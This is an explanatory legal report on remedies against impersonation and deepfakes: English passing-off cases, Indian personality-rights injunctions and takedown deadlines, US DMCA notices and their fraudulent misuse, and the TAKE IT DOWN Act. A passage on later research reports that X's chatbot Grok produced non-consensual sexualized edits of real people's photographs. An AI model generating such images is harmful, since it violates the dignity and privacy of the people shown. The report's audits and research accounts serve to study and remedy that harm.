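The UDRP can transfer a domain name that contains a trademark to the trademark's owner, but it does not help a victim when the impersonator copies only a face, a voice or a house style. In England and other common-law countries, such a victim may be able to sue for passing off, which means misrepresenting goods or services as another's and damaging that other's goodwill (the attraction a name or reputation has for customers). English judges developed this claim over centuries to protect traders. Indian judges have combined it with a right to privacy to create a remedy they can grant within days, even against unidentified people.

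### Plastic lemons and the three elements

The modern test comes from a dispute about lemon juice. Reckitt & Colman sold Jif juice in squeezable plastic lemons, and the American company Borden wanted to sell its own juice in similar ones. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, ruled for Reckitt & Colman. According to Casemine's *Reckitt and Colman Products Ltd v Borden Inc & Ors*, rivals could use lemon-sized containers only if they made the packaging distinctive enough. Lord Oliver set out what a claimant has to prove, and Lord Justice Kitchin summarized it in the Court of Appeal's *Fenty & Ors v Arcadia & Anr* (2015):

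- Goodwill: the public associates a name or "get-up" (the look of the goods) with what the claimant supplies.
- Misrepresentation: the defendant leads the public to believe, or is likely to, that its goods or services are the claimant's.
- Damage: the claimant suffers from that mistaken belief, or is likely to.

A claimant can therefore go to court before any damage has happened. According to a digest of the lemon case, *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc*, it is no defence that more careful customers would have noticed the difference. That rule suits deepfakes, because a video that looks fake on a second viewing can still deceive many of the people who scroll past it.

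### Domain names as instruments of fraud

The leading English case on internet identity is *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1998, the year before ICANN approved the UDRP. The defendants were two dealers, Conway and Nicholson, who registered famous names as domains without permission, including sainsbury.com, virgin.org and marksandspencer.com. They asked Burger King for £25,000 plus tax for burgerking.co.uk, and BT for £4,700 plus tax for bt.org. They argued that they had deceived nobody because they had not used the names.

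Lord Justice Aldous rejected this for two reasons. Anyone who looked up marksandspencer.co.uk in the public register would find One In A Million as its holder and assume a link with the retailer, so the registration itself was a misrepresentation. The names were also instruments of fraud, meaning things that equip someone to pass off. Aldous held that a judge should consider how similar the names are, what the defendant intends, the type of trade and other circumstances. If someone created a name to enable passing off, and any use of it would probably be fraudulent, the court can step in before anyone uses it.

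The dealers pointed out that other people are called Sainsbury and that other companies use the word Virgin. Aldous replied that the dealers had chosen the names for the goodwill attached to them, whatever an honest buyer might have done with them later.

Aldous relied on cases more than a century old. In *Farina v Silverlock* (1855), a printer sold copies of a rival's eau de Cologne labels to shopkeepers who knew they were copies. The court stopped the printer anyway, since the labels would let the shopkeepers cheat their customers. Aldous also set a limit, saying that a wine producer is not to blame if a waiter hides the bottle under a cloth and serves the wine as champagne. By this reasoning, software that can clone any voice is probably not an instrument of fraud, but a model built and advertised to reproduce one singer's voice might be. Fieldfisher's *trade mark applications can be instruments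 of fraud* describes a 2021 High Court ruling that applied the instrument-of-fraud principle beyond domain names, to trademark applications.

The case was quick for a lawsuit. BT complained about bt.org on 12 August 1997, and the first judge ruled on 28 November, without a trial because the basic facts were not in dispute. BT also knew whom to sue. But the promise Conway signed in November 1996 not to register BT's names again did not stop Nicholson from registering britishtelecom.com four months later.

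### A doctored photograph and a T-shirt

In 1999 the radio station Talk Radio, soon renamed TalkSport, advertised its Formula One coverage by mailing boxed packs to just under 1,000 potential advertisers. It had lawfully bought an agency photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine holding a mobile phone, and it replaced the phone with a radio carrying its logo so that he appeared to be listening to the station.

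The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003) sets out the test that Mr Justice Laddie applied at trial. A claimant alleging false endorsement must have had a significant reputation or goodwill at the time, and a "not insignificant section" of the market must have understood the defendant's actions to mean that the claimant endorsed the product. The two sides did not have to be in the same line of business.

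The station's sales director testified that the recipients would have seen at once that the picture was manipulated and found it funny. Ian Phillips, a manager at the Jordan racing team, noticed that it looked "tampered or set-up" and concluded from this that Irvine must have agreed to it. He phoned Irvine's manager to congratulate him on the deal. Laddie accepted that Phillips stood to gain from a ruling for Irvine, but found that the picture falsely implied an endorsement.

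Phillips's reaction matters for AI advertising because viewers may know that a celebrity's image is AI-generated and still assume the celebrity licensed it, as many celebrities now do. Labeling the image as AI-made would not correct that belief, so the label might not defeat a claim.

Irvine sued in December 2000, and the appeal ended in April 2003. Laddie had awarded £2,000. According to Osborne Clarke's *eddie appeals 2000 award for image use*, the appeal judges raised this to £25,000 and ordered TalkSport to contribute to Irvine's costs, which they put at £250,000. A claimant who lost a case like that could have owed many times more in legal costs than the damages at stake.

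In 2012 the fashion chain Topshop sold about 12,000 T-shirts printed with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty. The photographer owned the copyright and had licensed the picture to Topshop, so Rihanna could not sue for copyright infringement. She sued for passing off, arguing that buyers would think she had approved the shirt, and won at trial and on appeal.

Rihanna's win depended on the facts of her case. Topshop had run a competition in 2010 to win a shopping appointment with her, and had told its roughly 350,000 Twitter followers when she visited its London store, weeks before the shirt went on sale. The photograph came from a video shoot for her recent album and resembled the album's publicity pictures, so fans could mistake the shirt for official merchandise. The Court of Appeal accepted that printing a famous face on a shirt is not passing off in itself. Kitchin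 wrote that a claimant must show that the image misleads buyers and that their false belief influences the decision to buy. Topshop could have gone on selling the shirt if it had clearly told customers that Rihanna had not approved it.

RPC's *Court of Appeal confirms Rihanna's image protected* reports that one appeal judge thought neither Rihanna's history with Topshop nor the features of the photograph would have been enough alone. The law firm concluded that passing off will mostly protect people who already have merchandising lines, especially those with a previous connection to the defendant.

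### Why most private people cannot use it

English law has no general right to control the use of one's image. Lord Justice Kitchin said so in the Rihanna case, citing a House of Lords decision about the secretly photographed wedding of Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones. Anyone who objects to a fake has to bring another claim, such as breach of confidence, copyright or passing off.

Businesses can usually meet the requirements for passing off because they have customers. In *Sutherland v V2 Music Ltd* (2002), Mr Justice Laddie held that the law protects a small business's goodwill as much as a large one's, but that a reputation among too few people supports no claim. Neither side's barrister could say where that minimum lay. The claimants, a funk band from the late 1980s, had enough goodwill to win, and the television pop group they sued had to rename itself Liberty X.

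A private person usually has no customers and therefore no goodwill to damage. Professor David Taylor-Robinson, whose double recommended a probiotic on TikTok, could easily prove a misrepresentation but would find it harder to prove that the viewers were his customers. A court might accept his professional reputation as goodwill, but he would have to risk a large legal bill to test that argument.

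Politicians have much the same difficulty unless they sell something under their names. Alan Clark, a British Conservative politician, won a passing off claim in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had published a parody of his diaries under his name and photograph. Clark was a bestselling diarist, so the column could mislead his readers. Catherine Connolly, the candidate whose withdrawal was falsely announced in a deepfake, could not easily make that argument. Clark's case also shows that passing off can restrict satire if enough readers mistake it for the real thing.

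### The delayed British plan for a likeness right

In its 2026 report on copyright and AI, the British government found that copyright and performers' rights do not deal adequately with digital replicas, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The government acknowledged that better-known artists might be able to use passing off or register trademarks, and raised the possibility of a new "personality right". Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) reported in March that the government would consult on the idea.

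The consultation was due in summer 2026 but did not happen then. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to the minister she took to be responsible. In the letter, House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked when the consultation would begin and which minister now led on AI and copyright. At the end of November, the culture department promised to start it by the end of the year, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

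That promise came as the performers' union Equity published an open letter demanding personality rights. More than 6,000 people had signed it, according to *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026). Equity wants professional performers to have a property right in their appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. It also wants everyone, famous or not, to be able to object to an unauthorized digital replica. The second right would remove the need to prove goodwill and help people like Taylor-Robinson far more than the first.

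Current law can fail to protect even an actor. John Enser, a lawyer at CMS, told reporters that an actor's deepfaked voice probably infringes somebody's rights, but that those rights may belong to a film studio. Inquisitr also notes that making or sharing fake intimate images without permission is already a crime, whether or not the person shown is famous.

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed a broader ban, through a bill for September 2026 that would forbid anyone to create a "digital twin" of a person without explicit consent. Her provisional definition includes a twin's speech, personality and interactive capabilities, so it would cover a chatbot built to talk like a particular person, even if the chatbot had no face or voice. It would also cover the profiles that platforms build to target advertising, so the bill would apply to much more than impersonation.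 Bills that backbenchers introduce in this way seldom become law.

### How Indian judges made the remedy fast

Indian courts inherited passing off from England and at first applied it the same way. In *D.M. Entertainment v Baby Gift House* (2010), the Delhi High Court ruled against shops that sold singing dolls modeled on the pop star Daler Mehndi, because the dolls implied his endorsement. Judges have gradually combined passing off with India's constitutional right to privacy into "personality rights", which protect a person's name, image, voice and mannerisms. The claimant does not have to show that anybody believed the fake.

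Indian courts could already issue orders against unidentified defendants. These are called John Doe orders, after the placeholder name that English and American lawyers give to an unknown party. In 2002 the Delhi High Court granted one to a sports broadcaster against cable operators who were about to pirate its World Cup football coverage. English judges have granted similar orders against "persons unknown" since 2003, so the main difference between the two countries is the right that a claimant can enforce.

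Justice Prathiba Singh of the Delhi High Court adapted these tools to AI in *Anil Kapoor v Simply Life India*, decided on 20 September 2023. Kapoor, a film star since the 1980s, complained about unauthorized merchandise, people who falsely offered him as a motivational speaker, and AI-altered videos, some of them pornographic. Singh prohibited the named defendants and everyone else from exploiting his name, image, voice, nicknames or catchphrase "jhakaas" (roughly, "fantastic"), whether for money or not. She also ordered registrars to lock domain names containing his name. Under the UDRP, Kapoor would have needed a separate complaint for each unrelated domain holder.

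She reasoned that endorsements are part of a celebrity's livelihood, an idea close to the English concept of goodwill, but she also relied on privacy and dignity. She allowed news, parody, satire and criticism unless they tarnish the person. That limit is vague, because much satire is meant to tarnish its subject.

In *Arijit Singh v Codible Ventures*, decided by the Bombay High Court in July 2024, the singer Arijit Singh sued websites that offered tools to convert a recording into his voice. Justice R. I. Chagla held that providing such a tool without the singer's consent violated his personality rights, and treated the free availability of voice cloning as a threat to performers' careers. Singh's choice not to endorse brands did not weaken his claim. The decision resembles the old English ruling on the printer and his labels, except that Chagla did not need to find that listeners would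 mistake the clone for Singh.

### One order, step by step

The actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued in the Delhi High Court in September 2025 over websites, sellers and video channels that used her name and likeness. Some of the material was AI-generated and sexual. Justice Tejas Karia granted a temporary order on 9 September.

1. **Urgent hearing.** The claimant files a suit together with screenshots and a list of links, and asks for an interim injunction. A judge must normally notify the defendants first, but the civil procedure code allows an order without notice if delay would defeat its purpose. The judge asks whether the claimant has an apparently good case, whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. Platforms often send lawyers, but uploaders seldom know that the hearing is taking place.
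2. **Order against known and unknown defendants.** Karia restrained the named sellers and websites and, as John Does, anyone else doing the same thing.
3. **Listed links and deadlines.** Google had 72 hours to remove the links on the claimant's list. Karia gave the government's information technology and telecommunications departments seven days to have the links blocked.
4. **Disclosure.** Google also had to hand over the basic subscriber information that it held on the uploaders. The claimant can use it to replace the John Does with real names, unless the uploader gave false details.
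5. **New links.** Under the usual terms of these orders, the claimant can report further copies to the platform, or ask the court to add them to the existing case, without filing a new suit. If a platform thinks that a link is lawful, it can object and leave the decision to the judge.
6. **Reply.** An uploader can ask the court to change or cancel the order. The case then continues, in theory toward a trial.

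The accused's side is considered only after the removal, as in a platform takedown, but an independent judge has at least looked at the list. Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, obtained a similar order a day after hers, and Reuters counted 518 links and posts listed in the two orders. A judge hearing one side cannot study hundreds of links in an afternoon, so the check may not be thorough.

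Companies also use the procedure. In July 2024 the National Stock Exchange of India went to the Bombay High Court over deepfakes in which its chief executive appeared to recommend shares. Chagla ordered the platforms to act on the exchange's complaints within 10 hours. This is closer to a standing arrangement than to a single removal, which suits a fraud in which new copies keep appearing.

### Removal within two or three hours

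Indian law gives platforms a safe harbor if they follow government rules. The government notified an amendment shortening the deadlines in those rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February.

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a formal government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint by the person shown about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
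| Most other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The amendment also requires platforms to label realistic AI-generated material. The two- and three-hour limits are well within the nine hours that Truong and colleagues found effective, though they run from the order or the complaint, not from the post.

The two-hour rule matters more for ordinary people, because it is free, requires no court, and applies to anyone who is impersonated. A private person with a plausible complaint can now in principle get a faster answer than a film star can get from a court. The platform still decides whether the material looks like impersonation, but it has good reason to side with the complainant, since refusing puts its safe harbor at risk and removing a lawful post does it almost no harm. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that such deadlines leave no time for human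 review and push platforms toward automatic removal.

### Cost, satire and the platform-first rule

Fast court orders are available mainly to people who can afford them. The Delhi High Court hears ordinary civil suits only for claims above 20 million rupees (roughly $200,000), and smaller claims go to lower courts. Court fees rise with the value of the claim. Reuters described the Bachchans' filings as 1,500 pages long, and someone had to find and document every link. Most of the known claimants are actors, singers and cricketers, though finance influencers, spiritual leaders and television journalists have also succeeded. The right to privacy belongs to everyone, so an unknown person could in theory get the same order. But the judges' reasoning in these cases relies heavily on fame and its commercial value, which makes it difficult to apply to people who aren't famous.

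Claimants face only a small penalty for overreaching. India's procedure code lets a court award a defendant up to 50,000 rupees, a few hundred dollars, if the claimant sought an injunction on insufficient grounds. The maker of a removed meme is unlikely to hire a lawyer for that amount.

Judges have recognized the danger these orders pose to satire, though not consistently. In May 2024 the actor Jackie Shroff asked the Delhi High Court to act against a YouTuber who had edited his interviews into a comic compilation. Justice Sanjeev Narula stopped several sellers and an AI chatbot that imitated Shroff, but declined to order the video's removal before hearing from its creator, noting that a ban could discourage humor of this kind. When the film director Karan Johar sued in September 2025, Meta's lawyer objected that many of the listed posts were jokes by ordinary people, and the judge remarked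 that memes are not necessarily disparaging. In January 2026 the Madras High Court protected the actor and politician Kamal Haasan against unauthorized merchandise and fakes, but said its order did not cover satire or caricature.

An exception in a court order helps only if someone applies it to each link. The YouTuber in Shroff's case did better because the judge looked at the video. The defendants also did better in *Digital Collectibles v Galactus Funware* (2023), where both sides fully argued a dispute over trading cards showing cricketers. The Delhi High Court refused the injunction, holding that publicity rights are not absolute and do not prevent art, satire, news or the use of public information. Claimants have won far more easily when the uploader was absent from the case.

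In late 2025 the Delhi High Court began to push claimants to go to the platforms first. When the actor Ajay Devgn sued in November, Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked whether he had already complained to them. She granted him an order but warned that future claimants should use the complaint procedure before asking for urgent relief. In December she told platforms to treat the former cricketer Sunil Gavaskar's lawsuit as a complaint under the IT Rules and to decide it within a week. He returned to court eleven days later and received an injunction covering the remaining content.

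Her approach saves judges' time and gives platforms a chance to remove obvious fakes with little effort. It also delayed Gavaskar's case by more than a week, during which the remaining posts stayed up. The February amendment shortens that delay, since a platform now has two hours to deal with an impersonation complaint, and a claimant it refuses can go before a judge the next day. The sequence works less well for an unknown person, who can complain to the platform as easily as Gavaskar but probably can't afford to go to court.

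## Copyright takedown notices used against fakes

In the United States, a copyright notice is often a private person's fastest tool against a fake. It is free, needs no lawyer or judge, and works against platforms that Section 230 shields from most other complaints. The procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to deal with online piracy. Copyright protects songs, films and photographs but not faces, so many victims of impersonation cannot honestly send a notice.

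### From notice to restoration

Section 512 gives a platform its safe harbor from copyright damages if it removes material promptly after a proper complaint and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. The procedure, as U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes it, runs as follows:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends the platform a signed notice. It identifies the original work and the copy, gives contact details, and states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use. The sender also swears, under penalty of perjury, to being the owner or having the owner's authority.
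2. The platform removes the material "expeditiously". The law sets no number of hours, but the Copyright Office expects large companies to act faster than small ones.
3. The platform tells the uploader.
4. The uploader can send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name, address and telephone number, and the uploader must accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court.
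5. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant reports having sued the uploader.

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement in a notice, or of mistaken removal in a counter-notice, is liable for the resulting damages and legal fees.

The fourth step helps victims of impersonation because a scammer who answers has to give a name and address, and most will probably abandon the post instead. Anonymous satirists also have to identify themselves or abandon the post. If the uploader does answer, the victim has about two weeks to sue. Sending a notice does not require a registered copyright, but suing over an American work does, so someone who complained about a copied selfie may have to register it quickly.

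A notice can also help identify the impersonator. The complainant can ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena ordering the platform to disclose the uploader's details, without first filing a lawsuit. As with the Indian disclosure orders, those details are only as reliable as the information the uploader gave the platform.

### Who owns the picture

Copyright in a photo usually belongs to the photographer, so the U.S. Copyright Office advises that people can probably send a takedown notice about a selfie, but not about a picture someone else took of them unless the photographer authorizes it.

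Whether a fake infringes copyright depends on how it was made. Editing a selfie copies the selfie, so the person in it has a plausible claim. Professor David Taylor-Robinson's impersonators altered footage of a conference talk, and the copyright claim probably belonged to whoever filmed it. If an AI model generates a new picture of a face, it may be impossible to show that it copied a particular photograph. The victim cannot claim copyright in the fake itself either. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, so nobody owns an image that a machine generated on its own.

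Copyright protects voices even less. The copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, and the statute lets other people imitate them. A cloned voice speaking new words probably infringes no copyright, unless a court decides that copying the sample used to make the clone was unlawful.

Organizations are often better placed than individuals to use copyright notices. A broadcaster such as RTÉ owns its footage and graphics, and could send a notice about a fake bulletin that reused them. Goodyear observes in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that copyright and trademark claims have little to do with the humiliation that deepfakes cause.

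### The Michigan audit

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a University of Michigan study, tested how much the legal basis of a complaint matters. The researchers used an AI model to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist, then used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled nobody real. Ten new X accounts each posted all five pictures, making 50 posts. Posing as the women, the researchers reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement, then watched the posts for 21 days.

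X removed all 25 pictures reported as copyright infringement. The fastest removal took about 13 hours, the slowest less than 25, and the average was 20.3 hours. X also temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity, although its policy prohibited them, and took no action against the accounts that had posted them.

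The researchers attribute the difference to the law behind the copyright complaint. That is the most likely explanation, but the two routes also differed in other ways. The nudity form asked for official identification, while the copyright form asked for a street address and a link to the original. The test covered only one platform, and its posts averaged eight views, so it doesn't show how X would have treated a widely shared picture.

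The copyright notices stated that each picture belonged to the woman in it. That was probably false, since an AI model had generated the pictures, but X removed them anyway. The audit is therefore also evidence that a notice can succeed without a valid claim. The notices did need to be written with some care, because X had responded to a short message in an early trial by asking for more information.

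X sends a copyright complaint, including the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture, who may be a stalker or a former partner. Each notice removes only the post it lists. Li and colleagues found that a second copy stayed up even when the same account had posted both.

Outside the large platforms, copyright notices worked much less well. A companion study, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), followed more than 70,000 links to intimate images that people, mostly performers protecting commercial work, had reported under the DMCA. Websites removed only 4 percent within 48 hours and less than half within 60 days. Google took a median of 11.7 days to drop a link from its search results. Small sites accounted for most of the infringements, and some sites operate from countries where the threat of an American copyright suit has little effect.

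The audit describes conditions before the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since 19 May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. On the day the rule took effect, Li told Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, that it might fix the platform's failure that the audit had found, but victims would still have to find the images, document them and report every new copy.

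Later research has measured how many such images are made more than how quickly they are removed. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok, X's chatbot, generated an image. About 3 percent of the conversations produced a sexualized picture of a real person without consent, and 22.7 percent of the people targeted were private individuals. Users typically asked Grok to edit an existing photograph, for example to make the clothing more revealing. Copyright suits fakes made from existing photographs comparatively well, but only when the victim took the original.

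### Notices from impostors

A platform that checks ownership as lightly as X did is easy to fool. In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam who appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts (Google, 2023). According to its complaint, they used at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly to remove competing T-shirt sellers from search results. Google suspected fraud in notices against another half a million addresses. The men used the notices to impersonate others, giving false names and claiming at various times to represent Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers.

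Neither man appeared in court. The default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) permanently bars them from sending false notices and from opening Google accounts. An American court cannot easily enforce this order against people in Vietnam who have already used invented names.

False notices can also remove journalism from search results. One method is to copy an article onto a blog, backdate the copy, and report the original as plagiarism. *Frivolous Google copyright claims 'censor' Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025) describes more than 50 notices against reports that linked the gambling firm Soft2bet to blacklisted online casinos. In 39 of them, the sender posed as Investigate Europe, which had led the investigation, and accused the outlet's media partners of copying its work. Others relied on backdated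 Tumblr posts, which the senders deleted once Google had removed the real articles from its results. Partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia lost their search listings and won them back, but new false complaints followed. Nobody has established who sent the notices. Soft2bet did not answer questions about them and denies any wrongdoing in its business.

Google told Investigate Europe that it uses both software and people to detect fraud, including backdating. False notices still work at least some of the time. In June 2026 a sender using the name DRF Corporation complained that a Press Gazette article about a casino marketing company had copied a Reddit post, which was in fact about a different subject. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that the article immediately vanished from Google's results and returned after a few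 days. DRF Corporation had filed more than 10,000 requests. Google never told Press Gazette about the removal, and the publication learned of it from search specialists following the story.

Some people sell takedowns as a service. In summer 2026 YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after copyright complaints about three videos. A reporter posed as a customer and wrote to one of the complainants. OCCRP's *'I terminated this channel'* (2026) reports that the complainant said he worked from India, charged between $3,000 and $5,000 to take down a channel, and did not know who had ordered this takedown. After the reporter identified herself, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel.

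AI makes notices easier to produce, and so far the clearest evidence concerns careless notices more than malicious ones. TorrentFreak, a copyright news site, reported that Automattic received 2,431 notices at WordPress.com, which it runs, in the second half of 2025, 20 percent more than a year earlier, and rejected 86 percent of them outright. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) attributes 838 unusable notices to one sender, Enforcity, which sells AI-driven protection to OnlyFans creators. Enforcity's notices listed empty pages and searches that returned no results. The company told TorrentFreak that the problem might be the structure of the links, that it was improving its checks, and that Google removed 95.6 percent of the links it reported.

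Automattic's staff read suspicious notices by hand, so every false one takes time away from real complaints. The senders lose little by being wrong. Automattic suspects that the companies sending these notices are paid per report, accurate or not.

### Why liars seldom pay

The misrepresentation clause should deter this, but courts have read it narrowly. The leading case began in 2007, when Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small son dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music had YouTube remove it. Lenz sent a counter-notice, YouTube restored the video, and she sued Universal for misrepresentation. She argued that the clip was obviously fair use, the right to use a copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, comment or news.

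In 2015 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that because fair use is lawful, a copyright owner must consider it before stating that the law does not permit a use. The court applied a subjective test, under which the sender must sincerely believe that the material infringed, even if a reasonable person would not. An owner can therefore be liable for ignoring fair use, but not for considering it and sincerely reaching the wrong conclusion. The parties settled in 2018 without a trial, eleven years after the removal.

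A Massachusetts ruling in September 2026 shows how little consideration of fair use the law can require before someone sends a takedown notice. Waltham's public access television station had sent YouTube notices against 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who posted excerpts from city meetings. YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represents the journalists, the station employee responsible for the notices had read about fair use and watched a short video explaining it. The judge thought the employee's analysis might have been deficient but accepted that he sincerely believed the videos infringed copyright, and held that the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". EFF plans to appeal.

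The subjective test exists because copyright owners send notices quickly and in large numbers, and many would hesitate if every wrong guess about fair use could lead to a lawsuit. It should not protect an impostor, who knows that the claim is false. But impostors are hard to find and sue, and some judges have read the clause as not covering every lie. In October 2025 a California court considered notices that had led Amazon to remove a company's washing machines. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025) explains that the court held that the clause covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. Perjury law does cover a false claim to be the owner or the owner's agent, but law professor Eric Goldman, who writes the blog, says that nobody has ever been prosecuted for it.

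The clause also overrides most claims under state law, so a person who loses under it may have no other legal claim. The washing machine company lost and had to pay $27,000 toward its rival's legal fees over a related state claim.

Accusers sometimes lose in court. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (2024) describes a man angry about a takedown who created an account posing as an employee of the game company Bungie and sent 96 unauthorized notices in its name. A court ruled for Bungie in 2024. Goldman notes that the few successful plaintiffs often win because the defendant never appears in court, as happened in Google's case. Bungie and Google also had the money to trace and sue their opponents, which Monitori probably lacks.

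### Are most notices valid?

Copyright owners reply that only a small share of notices are abusive, since most are valid and hardly anyone contests them. Google's figures partly support this. Google processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, and it told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a proven record. TorrentFreak's *Google's Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70M Takedowns per Week* reports that one anti-piracy company, Link-Busters, sends about 70 million requests a week.

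Other services accept very different shares of the notices they receive. The table uses figures from Microsoft for its search engine Bing, from Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for websites the company hosts, and from Automattic.

| Service | Period | Copyright complaints | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing | January to June 2026 | 254.7 million links | 99.7% |
| Cloudflare hosting | January to June 2025 | 124,872 reports | 44% |
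| WordPress.com | July to December 2025 | 2,431 notices | 14% |

Some of the gap comes from differences in counting. Microsoft includes only notices that already meet the legal requirements, and Cloudflare's rejections include reports about material it had already dealt with. The services also receive different kinds of complaints. X accepted every one of the Michigan notices, but a high acceptance rate mostly shows that a platform accepts what it receives, not that the claims are true.

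Counter-notices are rare. Cloudflare received four counter-notices and appeals in the first half of 2025 after acting on 54,357 copyright reports, or about one for every 13,600. Over the same months it received 166 after about 123,000 actions against phishing, a rate 18 times as high. Copyright counter-notices may be rare because most removals are correct, but they also carry unusual risks, since the sender accepts the jurisdiction of a court that may be far away and invites a lawsuit. In *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026), Goldman describes sending a counter-notice over a bogus takedown, but concludes that most people who understand the risks might sensibly give in. The number of counter-notices is therefore a poor measure of how many removals were wrong.

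The copyright owners are probably right about the average, because a few professional senders protecting books and films send so many of the requests. But targeted abuse barely affects the average. DRF Corporation's 10,000 requests together would make up 0.0002 percent of Google's total for 2025, yet each could remove a news report from search results.

If the threat of liability weakens, platforms will have less need of a safe harbor and may become more willing to refuse doubtful notices. In April 2026 Google used a ruling in a case involving the internet provider Cox to defeat the last copyright claim in a lawsuit over textbook piracy, TorrentFreak reported. Weaker liability would protect journalists from false notices but also reduce the pressure that made X remove fake nudes within a day.

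If Congress extended the takedown procedure to faces and voices, as the proposed NO FAKES Act would, complaints would come from politicians, performers and private people as well as anti-piracy firms, and more of them would concern satire, criticism and news. The high share of valid notices about pirated books is therefore weak evidence of how honest or accurate complaints about likenesses would be.

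## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: removal within 48 hours

In the Michigan audit, X removed every fake nude that the researchers reported as copyright infringement and none that they reported as non-consensual nudity. Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, a person shown in an intimate image no longer needs a copyright claim to make a platform act. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an intimate picture or video after the person shown in it sends a valid request. The deadline applies no matter who made the image or whether it is real or AI-generated.

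The Act also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image, punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal provisions took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a process for removal requests.

### Which images and which platforms

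The Act applies when someone publishes an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Congress took the term from a 2022 law. Salon (2026) summarizes the term as an image that shows uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or a woman's nipples. A person is identifiable if the image appears with their face, their likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark. In a prosecution, posing for a picture or sending it to a partner does not prove that a person consented to its publication.

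The Act calls AI-made images of this kind "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that were created or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The section on removal covers "intimate visual depictions" and never mentions forgeries. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the FTC, which enforces the removal duty, tells platforms that it covers images made with AI. A platform might still dispute whether it has to remove a crude fake that would deceive nobody.

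The Act covers only intimate visual depictions, so most impersonation falls outside it. The fakes of Professor Taylor-Robinson and Catherine Connolly were not intimate, so neither person could have used it. The Act does not cover a cloned voice either, because a voice is not a visual depiction.

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for what its users post or send, including messages, videos, images, games and audio. A site also qualifies if publishing non-consensual intimate images is a regular part of its business. Congress exempted broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. It also let the FTC enforce the law against nonprofits, which are normally outside the agency's authority. Encrypted messaging services may have trouble complying,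 because a service that cannot see what its users send may be unable to find a reported picture.

### What a request must contain

A valid request is in writing and has four parts:

1. The signature, physical or electronic, of the person shown or of someone authorized to act for them.
2. Enough information for the platform to find the image.
3. A brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication was not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform confirm this.
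4. Contact details.

A removal request is easier to send than a copyright notice because the sender does not have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury or own the copyright. To make requests easier still, the FTC wants platforms to accept them from people without an account, give each one a tracking number and tell the sender the outcome. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that some of the FTC's guidance goes beyond the text of the statute.

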